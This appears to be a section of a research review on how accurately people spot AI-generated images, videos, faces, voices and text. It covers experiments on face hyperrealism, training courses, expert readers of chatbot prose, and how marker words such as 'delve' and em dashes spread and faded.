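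Högemann and colleagues showed the same 104 people images from five generators, so differences between participants could not explain differences between generators. Each person judged 25 photographs and 25 AI images of landscapes, buildings and interiors. Participants correctly identified 87% of the images from Kolors but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev, although the two models came out about a month apart in the summer of 2024. They identified an average of about 75% of the images from the other three generators.

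The order of difficulty matches the models' ranking on GenAI Arena, the public leaderboard that Högemann and colleagues used to choose them. FLUX.1-dev ranked first and was the hardest to recognise, while Kolors ranked fifth and was the easiest. Release order matches difficulty poorly, since Kolors is newer than both Playground models in the test. With five images per generator, only the gap between FLUX.1-dev and most of the others is statistically reliable, but that gap is consistent with visible flaws abruptly ceasing to be useful signs. Someone who did reasonably well with the other four generators would have been wrong most of the time with FLUX.1-dev, and could not have predicted this from the release dates.

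The differences between generators were smaller for portraits. Kim and colleagues report that, among portraits made in July 2025, the same viewers identified 88.9% of those from Imagen 3 and 80.4% of those from ChatGPT-4o as AI-generated. In the 2024 experiment by Kamali and colleagues, accuracy on portraits was 76% for Midjourney, 74% for Stable Diffusion and 73% for Firefly.

### Video

Video gives a generator more chances to make a mistake than an image does, because objects must keep their shape and move plausibly from frame to frame. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people each judged 20 clips and were right 75.3% of the time. Many of the fakes altered only part of a real video. Clips from Google's Veo 2 were harder to recognise as fake because their motion was more coherent.

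Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 AI clips, each AI clip the best of several attempts. Viewers caught 79% of the clips that LTX Video had animated from a still picture, apparently because the motion gave them away, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description. Because each method used a different model, the experiment can't show whether the method or the model made the difference. Viewers accepted 64% of the real clips and caught about 57% of the AI ones, which suggests they leaned slightly towards calling clips real, although Sarfraz and colleagues conclude the opposite.

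In November 2025, participants in *Sure Enough to Share?* judged whether clips of everyday scenes, such as cooking or melting glaciers, were real or AI-generated. The AI clips came from Veo 3, OpenAI's Sora 2 and Midjourney. Participants were right about 62% of the time. On average they had predicted 62%, so as a group they estimated their own accuracy well, though they overrated themselves compared with other people. Those who were more certain than their accuracy justified were also more willing to share the clips.

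Both experiments played the clips without sound. Veo 3 also generates speech and background noise, which could help viewers spot a fake or make it more convincing.

### Mistakes of drawing and mistakes of meaning

Some flaws are in how a picture is drawn, such as waxy skin or a sixth finger. Others are noticeable only to someone who thinks about what the picture shows. Kamali and colleagues sort flaws into five types. They compared how often each type appeared in the 218 harder images with how often viewers mentioned it across the whole experiment, using GPT-3.5 to sort the viewers' comments.

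| Type of flaw | Example | Share of harder AI images | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | guitar with slack strings | 59% | 21% |
| Anatomical | extra finger, overlong neck | 51% | 61% |
| Stylistic | waxy skin, cinematic look | 39% | 30% |
| Physical | shadows that point different ways | 9% | 15% |
| Sociocultural | swimsuits at a funeral | 6% | 4% |

Functional mistakes were the most common type in the 218 images that survived selection and often fooled people, yet viewers mentioned anatomy about three times as often. Part of the difference may come from easier images outside the 218, whose glaring anatomical errors drew comments. Habit probably contributes too. In Kellogg Insight's *When Put to the Test, Are We Any Good at Spotting AI* (2025), Matthew Groh, a co-author of the experiment, says that people often look only at the hands.

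Mistakes of meaning may last longer because they are so varied. A developer can improve hands with more and better pictures of hands, but no similar shortcut covers every tool, garment and musical instrument. Viewers need time, and sometimes knowledge, to spot these mistakes. Accuracy on images with functional mistakes was 18 percentage points higher with unlimited viewing than with a one-second glance, compared with 11 points for anatomical and stylistic mistakes. In Conjointly's first survey, older people did better than younger ones on a picture of a woman holding a badly drawn walkie-talkie, which Chow attributes to their familiarity with the device.

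Longer-lasting mistakes in a generator's output may still be of little help in recognizing generated images when people see only selected ones. Someone who wants to deceive can throw away a picture with slack guitar strings, or ask for a close-up portrait with hardly any objects.

An implausible scene can also suggest that an image is AI-generated. Unlike a rendering flaw, it comes mainly from what the user asked for, so better generators don't directly weaken this cue. The Pope in a designer puffer jacket would have been just as surprising in a flawless picture. But the cue doesn't help people spot a fake image of an ordinary street or kitchen, and real events are sometimes implausible too.

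Högemann and colleagues found that viewers relied on vaguer signs with FLUX.1-dev, the hardest generator in their survey. Many of the 35 comments on its images described them as too clean, too perfectly arranged or faintly uncanny. Retouched photographs can give the same impression, and it is hard to check, unlike the number of fingers on a hand. The more certain viewers felt about the FLUX.1-dev images, the more often they were wrong.

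## Artificial faces and voices, and what training people achieves

Researchers have studied portraits more closely than any other kind of artificial image. With some generators, viewers do worse than chance because they judge artificial faces to be real more often than photographs of real people. Psychologists call this effect hyperrealism. The generators that don't produce it help to show what causes it and whether training can correct it.

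### Faces that look more real than photographs

In Nightingale and Farid's 2022 experiment, 315 people each judged whether 128 faces were photographs or had been generated by StyleGAN2. Their accuracy was 48%, close to guessing. *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the data by race and found different results for White and non-White faces. People were guessing with non-White faces, and judged about half of the artificial ones and half of the photographs to be human. With White faces, they judged 69.5% of the artificial ones to be human but only 52.2% of the photographs, a d′ of −0.59.

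So people did respond to some difference between artificial and real White faces, but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Miller and colleagues confirmed this with 124 White American adults, who each judged 50 artificial and 50 real White faces, after the researchers had screened out faces with obvious flaws. Participants thought 65.9% of the artificial faces were human, compared with 51.1% of the real ones, and the three faces that most often passed as human were all artificial. Overall, they were right about 43% of the time, so reversing every answer would have raised their score to about 57%.

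### Why the cues point the wrong way

The proposed explanation starts from face-space theory, which the psychologist Valentine put forward in 1991. In this theory, people represent each face as a point in a space with many dimensions, with the average face at the centre. Most real faces cluster near the centre, while unusual ones lie further out. A face near the centre has many close neighbours, so it is easy to confuse with others and hard to remember, but it also feels familiar and tends to be attractive.

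A generator trained on photographs learns the most common features most strongly, so its faces should be closer to the average than real faces are. About 69% of the faces in StyleGAN2's training photographs were White, which could make its White faces especially average.

To test this, Miller and colleagues had another 610 people, who didn't know that any of the faces were artificial, rate the same faces on qualities such as symmetry and memorability. They rated the artificial faces as more average, familiar and attractive than the real ones, and less memorable. The researchers then compared how each of 14 qualities related to whether a face was artificial with how the first group had used that quality.

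Viewers took well-proportioned, familiar and unmemorable faces to be human, although all three qualities were signs that a face was AI-generated. They interpreted attractiveness, symmetry and lighting correctly, but the three misleading qualities together influenced them nearly twice as much. A program given only the raters' scores classified 94% of the faces correctly, so the visible differences were enough to identify most of the faces.

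Averageness distinguished artificial faces from real ones but hardly affected viewers' answers. Ivory and colleagues also cite a 2026 conference paper by two members of their team, which found that closeness to the average face doesn't reliably predict how real an artificial face looks. Face-space theory therefore seems to explain how StyleGAN2's faces differ from real ones better than it explains why people think those faces are real. People may think so because of related impressions, above all good proportions.

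Viewers who made more mistakes on artificial faces tended to be more confident in their judgments of them (a correlation of 0.39). Miller and colleagues call this a Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at a task overrate their ability. With photographs of real people, the more confident viewers made slightly fewer mistakes.

There may be a simpler reason. Confidence probably depends on how strongly a face seems to suggest one answer. When the cues point to the wrong answer, the viewers who respond to them most strongly will be both the most confident and the most often wrong. Ivory and colleagues used an easier set of artificial faces and found the usual pattern, that people were more confident when they were right (3.83 on a five-point scale) than when they were wrong (3.51).

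### Hyperrealism comes and goes with the pictures

That easier set came from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. The 172 participants saw 20 Firefly faces and 20 photographs for 2.75 seconds each, and judged 65.48% correctly. They thought about 74% of the photographs and 43% of the Firefly faces were real, so the Firefly faces showed no hyperrealism.

Ivory and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that diffusion models may produce faces that are less average than StyleGAN2's. Their participants rated the Firefly faces as slightly more likely to stand out in a crowd than the real ones, the reverse of the earlier result. But the difference was only 0.13 on a five-point scale, and people rated each face just after deciding whether it was real, which may have influenced the rating. The other explanation is that hyperrealism may occur only with faces close to the ones a viewer grew up with.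 Firefly's faces came from four ethnic groups, whereas all of Miller's faces and participants were White.

Diversity can't be the whole explanation. StyleGAN2's non-White faces weren't hyperreal either, but people still did no better than chance on them, so that result wouldn't predict 65% accuracy. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) used only White faces, from the website Generated Photos, and its 54 participants also scored about 65%. These pictures were in greyscale and showed only the inner part of the face.

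Faces made by diffusion models can be hard to spot too. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 96 photographs, split equally among four ethnic groups, and asked for a fictional person in the style of each one. ChatGPT passed the descriptions to DALL·E, a diffusion model. The 110 participants were right 43% of the time and recognised only about a fifth of the artificial faces, so hyperrealism appeared again, with a diffusion model and diverse faces.

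How closely the real and artificial pictures match may matter more than either explanation. Kramer and colleagues had ChatGPT copy each photograph's background and lighting, then adjusted the blur, contrast and colour of the results by hand. The pictures in the StyleGAN2 experiments also matched closely, because the real faces came from Flickr-Faces-HQ, the collection that StyleGAN2's developers had used to train it. Ivory and colleagues took their photographs from this collection too, but matched the Firefly faces to them only by sex and ethnicity, so some participants may have noticed a difference in photographic style. Such a difference could also help explain why viewers in Kim and colleagues' experiment recognised 80% of ChatGPT portraits.

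A comparison within the same group of people also suggests that detection depends on the pictures. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025) tested 184 people in the spring of 2024. Before training, they recognised about 25% of StyleGAN2 faces as synthetic and about 89% of faces from a diffusion tool. The test used only four images of each kind, and faces from other diffusion tools might be harder to recognise.

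*Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) adds StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2. The table lists its result for untrained people of ordinary ability, recruited online. Where a study doesn't give d′, the value in the table is calculated from the study's average rates.

| Experiment | Generator | Faces | Artificial faces recognised | d′ |
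|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid | StyleGAN2 | White | 31% | −0.59 |
| Nightingale and Farid | StyleGAN2 | non-White | 50% | about 0 |
| Miller and colleagues | StyleGAN2 | White | 34% | −0.49 |
| Gray and colleagues | StyleGAN3 | three-quarters White | 31% | −0.49 |
| Kramer and colleagues | ChatGPT with DALL·E | four ethnic groups | about 20% | −0.50 |
| Sulimani and colleagues | Generated Photos | White | 65% | about 0.8 |
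| Ivory and colleagues | Adobe Firefly | four ethnic groups | 57% | 0.85 |

Sensitivity is clearly negative for some generators and clearly positive for others, and both groups include newer generators, so the results don't show a steady decline. They also don't support treating hyperrealism as a permanent stage that artificial faces reached around 2022. However, the Firefly result doesn't show that hyperrealism is over, because a generator that imitates the right photographs closely enough can bring it back.

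### People with exceptional face recognition

Super-recognisers are people who score far above average on tests of recognising and matching real faces, and some police forces use their skills. Gray and colleagues found that, without training, super-recognisers had a d′ of 0.02 on StyleGAN3 faces. That is about what guessing would produce, but ordinary viewers did worse because the faces misled them.

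ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes an experiment by the Australian National University and UNSW Sydney with 36 super-recognisers and 89 other people. The others were slightly better than chance at spotting AI faces, and the super-recognisers narrowly beat them. Some ordinary participants outscored some super-recognisers. The super-recognisers were more sensitive than the others to faces that were unusually average and symmetrical.

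ANU attributes the difficulty to "the most advanced face-generation systems". But Gray and colleagues cite a 2024 preprint by some of the same researchers that used StyleGAN2, a 2020 system, so the system may be older than ANU's description suggests. Super-recognisers beat chance with StyleGAN2 faces in that preprint but not with StyleGAN3 faces, and Gray and colleagues take this as a sign that faces from newer GANs are harder to recognise. This is weak evidence because the experiments used different people and pictures. Ordinary viewers were misled as badly by StyleGAN2 in Miller's experiment as by StyleGAN3 in Gray's.

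### Voices

Artificial voices have become as convincing as real ones, at least in short recordings, but apparently not more so. In October 2024, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues played people single sentences from 40 real speakers and 40 artificial voices made with ElevenLabs, a commercial voice generator (*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, 2025). Some of the artificial voices were generic, and others were clones of the real speakers, each made from about four minutes of recordings.

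Listeners judged 41% of the generic voices to be human, compared with 81% of the real ones. A second group judged 58% of the clones to be human, compared with 62% of the real voices, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Their average d′ was 0.10. So people could often recognise one company's generic voices but not its clones, although both were tested in the same month.

Better fakes can make people doubt genuine recordings as well as accept false ones. The real recordings were identical in both tests, but listeners judged 81% of them to be human when the artificial voices were generic and only 62% when they were clones. Lavan and colleagues suspect that listeners began to second-guess themselves. A third group heard all three kinds together and judged 72% of the real voices, 70% of the clones and 39% of the generic voices to be human.

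Ivory and colleagues used the same clones to test whether people who judge faces well also judge voices well. Participants judged the voices correctly about 54% of the time, and their scores for faces explained only about 2% of the variation in their scores for voices. The researchers conclude that courts and police shouldn't assume that an expert on artificial faces can also judge recordings.

That advice is sensible, but the experiment could easily have missed a shared skill. With 20 real and 20 cloned voices, luck alone would give listeners' d′ values a standard deviation of about 0.4. The actual figure was 0.45, so most of the differences between listeners were probably due to luck, and such differences can't correlate with anything. An easier or much longer voice test would better show whether the skill is shared.

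People also couldn't usefully tell when they were right about voices, although they could to some extent with faces. Listeners who relied on breathing did slightly better, which is puzzling because Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths from their recordings. Ivory and colleagues tested eight cues, so that result may be due to chance.

### Teaching people to look for flaws

Most training for faces teaches people to find mistakes in the picture. Nightingale and Farid gave a new group a short lesson of this kind and told them after each answer whether they were right. Their accuracy was 59%, as Rehman and colleagues report. (Sulimani and colleagues describe the same experiment as showing no improvement, but Gray and colleagues also report a gain of about ten points.)

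Gray and colleagues designed a five-minute lesson in which participants saw six StyleGAN3 faces with the flaws pointed out, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, and then judged ten faces with feedback. Trained super-recognisers had a d′ of 0.74, where 0 is chance, compared with 0.02 for untrained ones. Among people of ordinary ability, d′ was −0.49 without training, which is worse than chance, and −0.07 with it, which is close to chance.

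Trained participants had also lost the usual tendency to answer "real". To rule out that effect, Gray and colleagues showed other participants a real and an artificial face side by side and asked which was artificial. The gains were smaller in this test. Trained super-recognisers were right 64% of the time, against 54% for untrained ones, while ordinary viewers scored 48% with training and 42% without.

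Training also made people slower. Ordinary viewers who judged single faces took about 3.0 seconds with training and 1.6 seconds without it. Among the trained viewers, those who took longer tended to do better, so part of the benefit may come from looking more carefully.

The face researcher Meike Ramon, who reviewed the paper before publication, objected that nobody had retested the participants later. Ramon also pointed out, according to Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*, that the trained and untrained groups contained different people, so the experiment can't show how much any individual improved.

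Training people to spot flaws in fake pictures can only work while the pictures contain those flaws. Gray and colleagues trained people to spot morphs, which are identity photographs that blend two people's faces. In one experiment, the morphs still had blurred hair and jawlines, and training helped. In another, the researchers removed those flaws and taught subtler signs such as smooth skin, and training had no effect. If a new face generator stopped making the mistakes people had been taught to look for, their training could stop helping as soon as that generator was released, however well they remembered it.

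### When training mainly makes people suspicious

Rehman and colleagues tested the same people before and after training, and compared them with a control group that took a coffee break. The lesson taught participants to examine a face region by region, starting with the ears, and showed them typical flaws of GAN and diffusion images. Afterwards they recognised 79% of the artificial faces, up from 57%, but accepted 63% of the real photographs as genuine, down from 78%, so their overall accuracy rose by less than four percentage points. The control group's results hardly changed.

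Calculated from these averages, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.94 before training to 1.15 afterwards, and bias (c) moved from +0.30 to −0.24. Participants became a little better at telling real faces from artificial ones and much more willing to call any face artificial.

The small improvement came entirely from the StyleGAN2 faces, for which d′ rose from about 0.1 to 0.7. People also recognised more of the diffusion faces, 95% compared with 89% before, but d′ stayed at about 2.0, so the increase came from a greater readiness to call any face fake. Each of these figures is based on four images, and the diffusion faces were so easy to recognise that people had little left to learn.

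Half of the faces in this experiment were artificial, so mistaking real faces for artificial ones lowered accuracy less than it would where artificial faces are rarer. Suppose only 5% of the profile pictures on a website are artificial, and people judge them with the same error rates. They would be right about 77% of the time before training, but only 64% after it. The share of their "artificial" verdicts that were correct would also fall, from about 12% to 10%. Training that raises accuracy in the laboratory could therefore make people worse at judging the faces they see online.

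McGuire and colleagues, who made the Firefly faces that Ivory and colleagues used, also tried training people. According to Ivory and colleagues' summary of that 2026 paper, the training made participants more sceptical but not more accurate.

### Teaching people to reverse their first impressions

Two newer courses use the findings on hyperrealism. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes one of them, DISCERN-AI, a session of 15 to 20 minutes. It teaches people that proportionate and familiar faces may be artificial, while memorable ones suggest a real person. Trainees also learn to be wary of very polished pictures and to ignore smooth skin and smiles. Their accuracy rose from below chance to above it. They recognised more artificial faces and mistook fewer real ones for artificial, so they weren't simply calling more faces artificial. The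 preprint on this work, *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*, reports four experiments with 661 people, using faces generated by StyleGAN2.

The other course, from Dawel, George and colleagues' *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (2026), draws people's attention to six general qualities, including symmetry, attractiveness and distinctiveness. According to ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), trainees improved, the best became nearly perfect, and a team in Canada got the same result with new participants. Less than five months earlier, ANU's announcement about super-recognisers had suggested that this skill wasn't easy to teach.

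One reason these courses work may be that people already notice the relevant qualities and only have to change what they conclude from them. That should be easier than learning to see a flaw they have never noticed. But most of the evidence concerns one family of generators.

| Training | Generator | Last test of the gain | Test on a newer generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid | StyleGAN2 | same session | none |
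| Gray and colleagues | StyleGAN3 | same session | none |
| Rehman and colleagues | StyleGAN2 and one diffusion tool | same session | none |
| University of Southampton | StyleGAN2 | 20 days later | none reported |
| Dawel and colleagues | StyleGAN | lasting benefit still to be shown | still to be done |

The 20-day result shows that people remember the Southampton lesson, but it won't help if the next generator's faces differ from real ones in other ways. Attractiveness looks promising as a cue that transfers, because Sulimani's participants rated the attractiveness of faces from another generator, Generated Photos, at 4.6 out of 7 and that of real faces at 3.6. Artificial faces may also remain rather average because, as Scientific American explains, generators compose a face from patterns that many training images share.

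Other parts of the advice could backfire. Firefly's faces seemed slightly more distinctive than real ones, so people who had learned to trust distinctive faces might mistake them for real. Ivory's participants who relied on smooth skin were also more accurate, although the Southampton course tells people to ignore it. That advice was right for StyleGAN2, where smoothness made viewers suspicious without making them more accurate. Trainees can't know which rules still hold for a new generator.

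Miller and colleagues warned that training could make people more overconfident as the cues went out of date, and suggested teaching people how convincing artificial faces can be. But general warnings may also make people reject more real photographs.

Comparing a picture with known photographs can also help people, without their having to learn the signs of a particular generator. Kramer and colleagues had ChatGPT produce pictures of 100 celebrities, and people were right only 52% of the time about whether a picture was real. Knowing the celebrity's face well helped them accept genuine photographs but didn't help them catch artificial ones. When two photographs labelled as real appeared beside the picture in question, accuracy rose to only 58%, mainly because people caught more of the fakes. This method can't help with a fake profile of an invented person, because there are no genuine photographs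 to compare.

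## Words and style that people take as signs of machine writing

Someone reading a suspicious text has to judge it by wording, tone and punctuation. Most people do this little better than guessing, but people who write with chatbots regularly can be very good at it. They know how chatbots tend to write, and that changes as developers release new models.

### Untrained readers before ChatGPT

The early experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they used models that came before ChatGPT. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) asked 780 US crowdworkers to judge whether a person or a machine had written each of five passages from stories, local news or recipes. Those who judged text from GPT-2 were right 57.9% of the time, while those who judged text from its successor, GPT-3, were right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. The drop was largest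 for stories, from 62% to 48%. Readers were about equally confident with both models.

The readers often gave contradictory reasons. Some took spelling mistakes or a formal tone as signs of a machine, and others as signs of a person. Clark and colleagues then gave 1,170 new readers a short lesson that used instructions, examples or pairs of texts. The best lesson raised accuracy to only 55%, with no reliable gain for any one kind of text.

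*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) examines the rules people use to judge whether text is AI-generated. Across six experiments, 4,600 people read self-descriptions from job, dating and home-sharing profiles, some of them AI-generated. In the three main experiments, people were right 50–52% of the time, and neither payment for correct answers nor immediate feedback improved their accuracy. But they agreed with each other more often than chance would predict, so they seemed to share some rules.

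Most of the rules were bad. People took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human author, although both were about equally common in AI and human profiles. They were slightly more suspicious of profiles with grammatical mistakes, which were less likely to be AI-generated. Repetition was a useful cue, but people gave it little weight when deciding who had written a profile. When other readers were asked only whether a profile was repetitive or made no sense, their answers identified AI profiles with 58.8% accuracy.

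These rules also made readers easy to fool. When Jakesch and colleagues selected AI profiles that fitted the rules, readers judged 65.7% of them to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles written by people. That is a d′ of about −0.36, a milder version of the hyperrealism found with some artificial faces.

### People who write with chatbots

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) reports tests in which nine paid native English speakers judged non-fiction articles. Each test had 30 articles from American newspapers and magazines and 30 that a model had written to the same titles. The four readers who never used language models, or didn't use them for writing, caught 56.7% of GPT-4o's articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, a d′ of roughly 0.1. The five who often used language models for writing caught 92.7% and flagged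 3.3% of the human ones, a d′ of about 3.3. These five had no training and never learned which of their answers were right.

The five readers' success is unlikely to be luck, even though the sample is small. Russell and colleagues found one excellent reader first, then recruited four others with similar backgrounds, and all four also did well.

The five experts then took four harder tests. The first used articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from a different company, and the second used paraphrased GPT-4o articles. The third used o1-Pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study. For the fourth, the researchers gave o1-Pro the experts' list of signs and told it to avoid them. The table shows the share of AI articles each expert caught.

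| Expert | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, avoiding known signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% |
| 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

The experts' majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles. Their average fell from 92.7% with GPT-4o to 79.3% with o1-Pro, entirely because of Expert 3. Expert 3 took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-Pro used both. The other experts relied on different cues and did about as well as before.

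Expert 2 depended most on typical AI words and had trouble with Claude, because the words it uses often were unfamiliar. This reader caught 80% of Claude's articles but also mistook 30% of the human ones for AI writing. Yet three other experts who had never used Claude caught at least 96.7%, so much of what people learn from one company's model carries over to another's.

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, citing words such as "vibrant", "crucial" and "testament". They mentioned sentence patterns in 36%, a lack of originality in 24% and quotations that all sounded alike in 22%. One expert noticed that the same names recurred. Someone called Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

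These expert readers mentioned typical AI words even more often for paraphrased articles than for the originals, although paraphrasing defeats some detectors. Vocabulary was less useful with o1-Pro, especially when the model was instructed to avoid the known signs. Readers cited it in 57% of correct explanations for ordinary o1-Pro articles and 42% for the disguised ones. They then noticed other signs, such as how often the disguised articles gave people titles like "Dr." and "Prof."

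### How researchers measure the rise of a word

Of these cues, "delve" has the best-documented history. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues counted how many of 15.1 million biomedical abstracts contained each word in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025). They estimated how common each word would have been in 2024 without chatbots by extending its trend from 2021 and 2022 in a straight line.

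The ratio of a word's observed share of abstracts to its expected share highlights rare words that suddenly spread, while the difference between the two shares highlights common words that became more common. In 2024, "delves" was 28 times as common as expected, and the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. The Covid pandemic had mostly increased the use of nouns related to the subject, such as "pandemic". In 2024, almost all the words that appeared more often than expected were style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs.

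The gap also gives a minimum for how many abstracts a model has written or edited. Let β be that share, and let m be the share of those abstracts that contain the word. Then

p = (1 − β)q + βm

and since m can't be more than 1,

β ≥ (p − q)/(1 − q)

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) gives the example of "these", which appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with an expected 33%. A model must therefore have worked on at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, of the abstracts. A large group of words gives a better estimate, because nearly every text that a model has edited will contain at least one word from the group. Using this method, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that models had worked on 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers by the end of 2025.

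These estimates assume that human writing would have followed its old trend without models, an assumption that becomes less certain every year. They are also of little use for judging any one author. If models caused the whole excess, they supplied the word in about 27 of every 28 abstracts containing "delves" in 2024, but in only about a third of those containing "these" in December 2025. Even "delves" doesn't show whether a model wrote the abstract or only polished it, and most AI-edited abstracts don't contain the word. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) likewise warns against using marker words alone to judge who wrote a text.

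### Why "delve" declined

"Delve" became notorious about 16 months after ChatGPT's release. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) cites public posts from 30 March to 1 April 2024, including one titled "Delving into 'delve'". Research papers that named "intricate", "pivotal" and "showcasing" as AI words appeared at about the same time. In *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), Geng and Trotta examined 1.29 million abstracts on the preprint server arXiv and found that use of these words began to fall in April 2024.

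Newer models, authors who edit the word out, and people who pick it up from chatbots could all affect how often it is used. The fall had begun before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May, although another group of researchers had attributed it to that model. But when Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models from several companies rewrite 2,000 abstracts from 2022 for *Beyond Via*, the newer models no longer favoured "delve" or "intricate". That helps explain why these words haven't come back.

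Geng and Trotta think the decline began when authors removed words that had become embarrassing. Very few words peaked in early 2024, whereas a switch to a new model would probably have changed the frequency of many words at once. "Significant", another word that ChatGPT uses often, continued to spread. It had received less publicity and is too ordinary to arouse suspicion. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) notes that other signs of AI use increased throughout 2024, so authors apparently kept using chatbots.

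Speech helps to show whether people have absorbed "delve", since nobody can paste a chatbot's answer into an unscripted conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 824,634 podcast episodes screened for unscripted speech. They compared "delve" with a weighted mix of other words that had followed the same trend in use before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than this comparison predicted.

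They also had 496 people play a picture game with a chatbot that used certain words, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

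People may have started saying "delve" because they absorbed it from chatbots, but that doesn't explain why its use then declined. Its use in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and later fell below the expected level, by an estimated 35% in a sample covering all topics (95% confidence interval: 7% to 57%). This suggests that people now avoid the word, because if they had only stopped hearing it from chatbots, its use should have returned to its old level. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above the expected level in science and technology podcasts.

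Authors probably started the word's decline in writing, and newer models have kept it rare. People also pick up such words from chatbots, which works against both effects and makes the words less useful as cues. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found only a moderate change in unscripted speech and noted that chatbots may have sped up existing trends.

How much people have absorbed is harder to measure in writing, because a model may have edited the text. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found that words expressing caution were 13% less common in engineering abstracts than earlier trends predicted, while emphatic words were 20% more common. Holzwarth and colleagues found that papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers used to contain far fewer of the marker words than papers from English-speaking countries,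 but had nearly caught up by 2025. Whatever the cause, readers will see more machine-like prose under human names. When Russell's experts mistook human articles for AI, they already cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations.

### New words, dashes and Wikipedia's list

Other cues became stronger as "delve" faded. Geng and colleagues found that newer models tend to put "via" and "beyond" in the titles of papers, and that both words became unusually common in real titles from 2025. "Together" first became rarer in abstracts and then much more common, probably because older and newer models use it differently. Even "the" and "of" have become less common. Authors are unlikely to notice such changes, so they have little reason to reverse them.

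Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* tracks several cues on 490,000 English-language web pages. They include a vocabulary list of 27 entries, such as "delve", "crucial" and "key", and negative parallelism, the pattern "it's not just this, it's that". Frequency is given as uses per 10,000 words.

| Half-year | AI vocabulary | Em dashes | Negative parallelism |
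|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 11.9 | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| Late 2023 | 21.4 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Early 2024 | 25.7 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| Late 2024 | 23.6 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Early 2025 | 24.8 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Late 2025 | 28.2 | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| Early 2026 | 26.0 | 11.2 | 2.4 |

Use of the vocabulary more than doubled within a year and has changed little since. Em dashes only became more common in 2025, and their use had more than doubled by early 2026. Russell's January 2025 guide to the experts' clues says that AI text usually avoids dashes. That rule would soon have misled readers about text from many chatbots.

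How well em dashes indicate machine writing also depends on the model. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) tested twelve models with instructions to avoid formatting such as headings and bullet points. Meta's Llama models used no em dashes, while GPT-4.1 used 9.1 per 1,000 words, about eight times the web average for early 2026. Some models still used em dashes when told not to.

People may use fewer em dashes partly because standard keyboards have no key for them, as *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) points out. That paper reports a rise in em-dash use in congressional press releases between 2021 and 2025, and *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports one in medical preprints. Old documents make poor comparisons because their em-dash counts can depend on how they were scanned. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) found this problem in early conference papers, although there was still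 a real increase when all types of dash were counted together.

Publicity stopped the spread of "delve" but hasn't stopped the spread of dashes. Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a public list of signs of AI writing. By October 2025 it included the assurance that "No one is taking your em-dashes away", according to FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025). Dashes still became more common on the web after that. Part of the difference may be that researchers check their abstracts more carefully than most website owners check their pages.

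Wikipedia's list *Signs of AI writing* received wide attention in August 2025, when Smith (2025), in *How to disguise your AI writing*, recommended it both to people who want to spot AI text and to people who want to hide it. Hicks (2025) saved a copy of the list in *LLM writing is shallow and superficial* on 7 September 2025. That copy begins with the habit of overstating what a subject symbolises. In October 2026, the list still included a similar habit, exaggerating significance and legacy.

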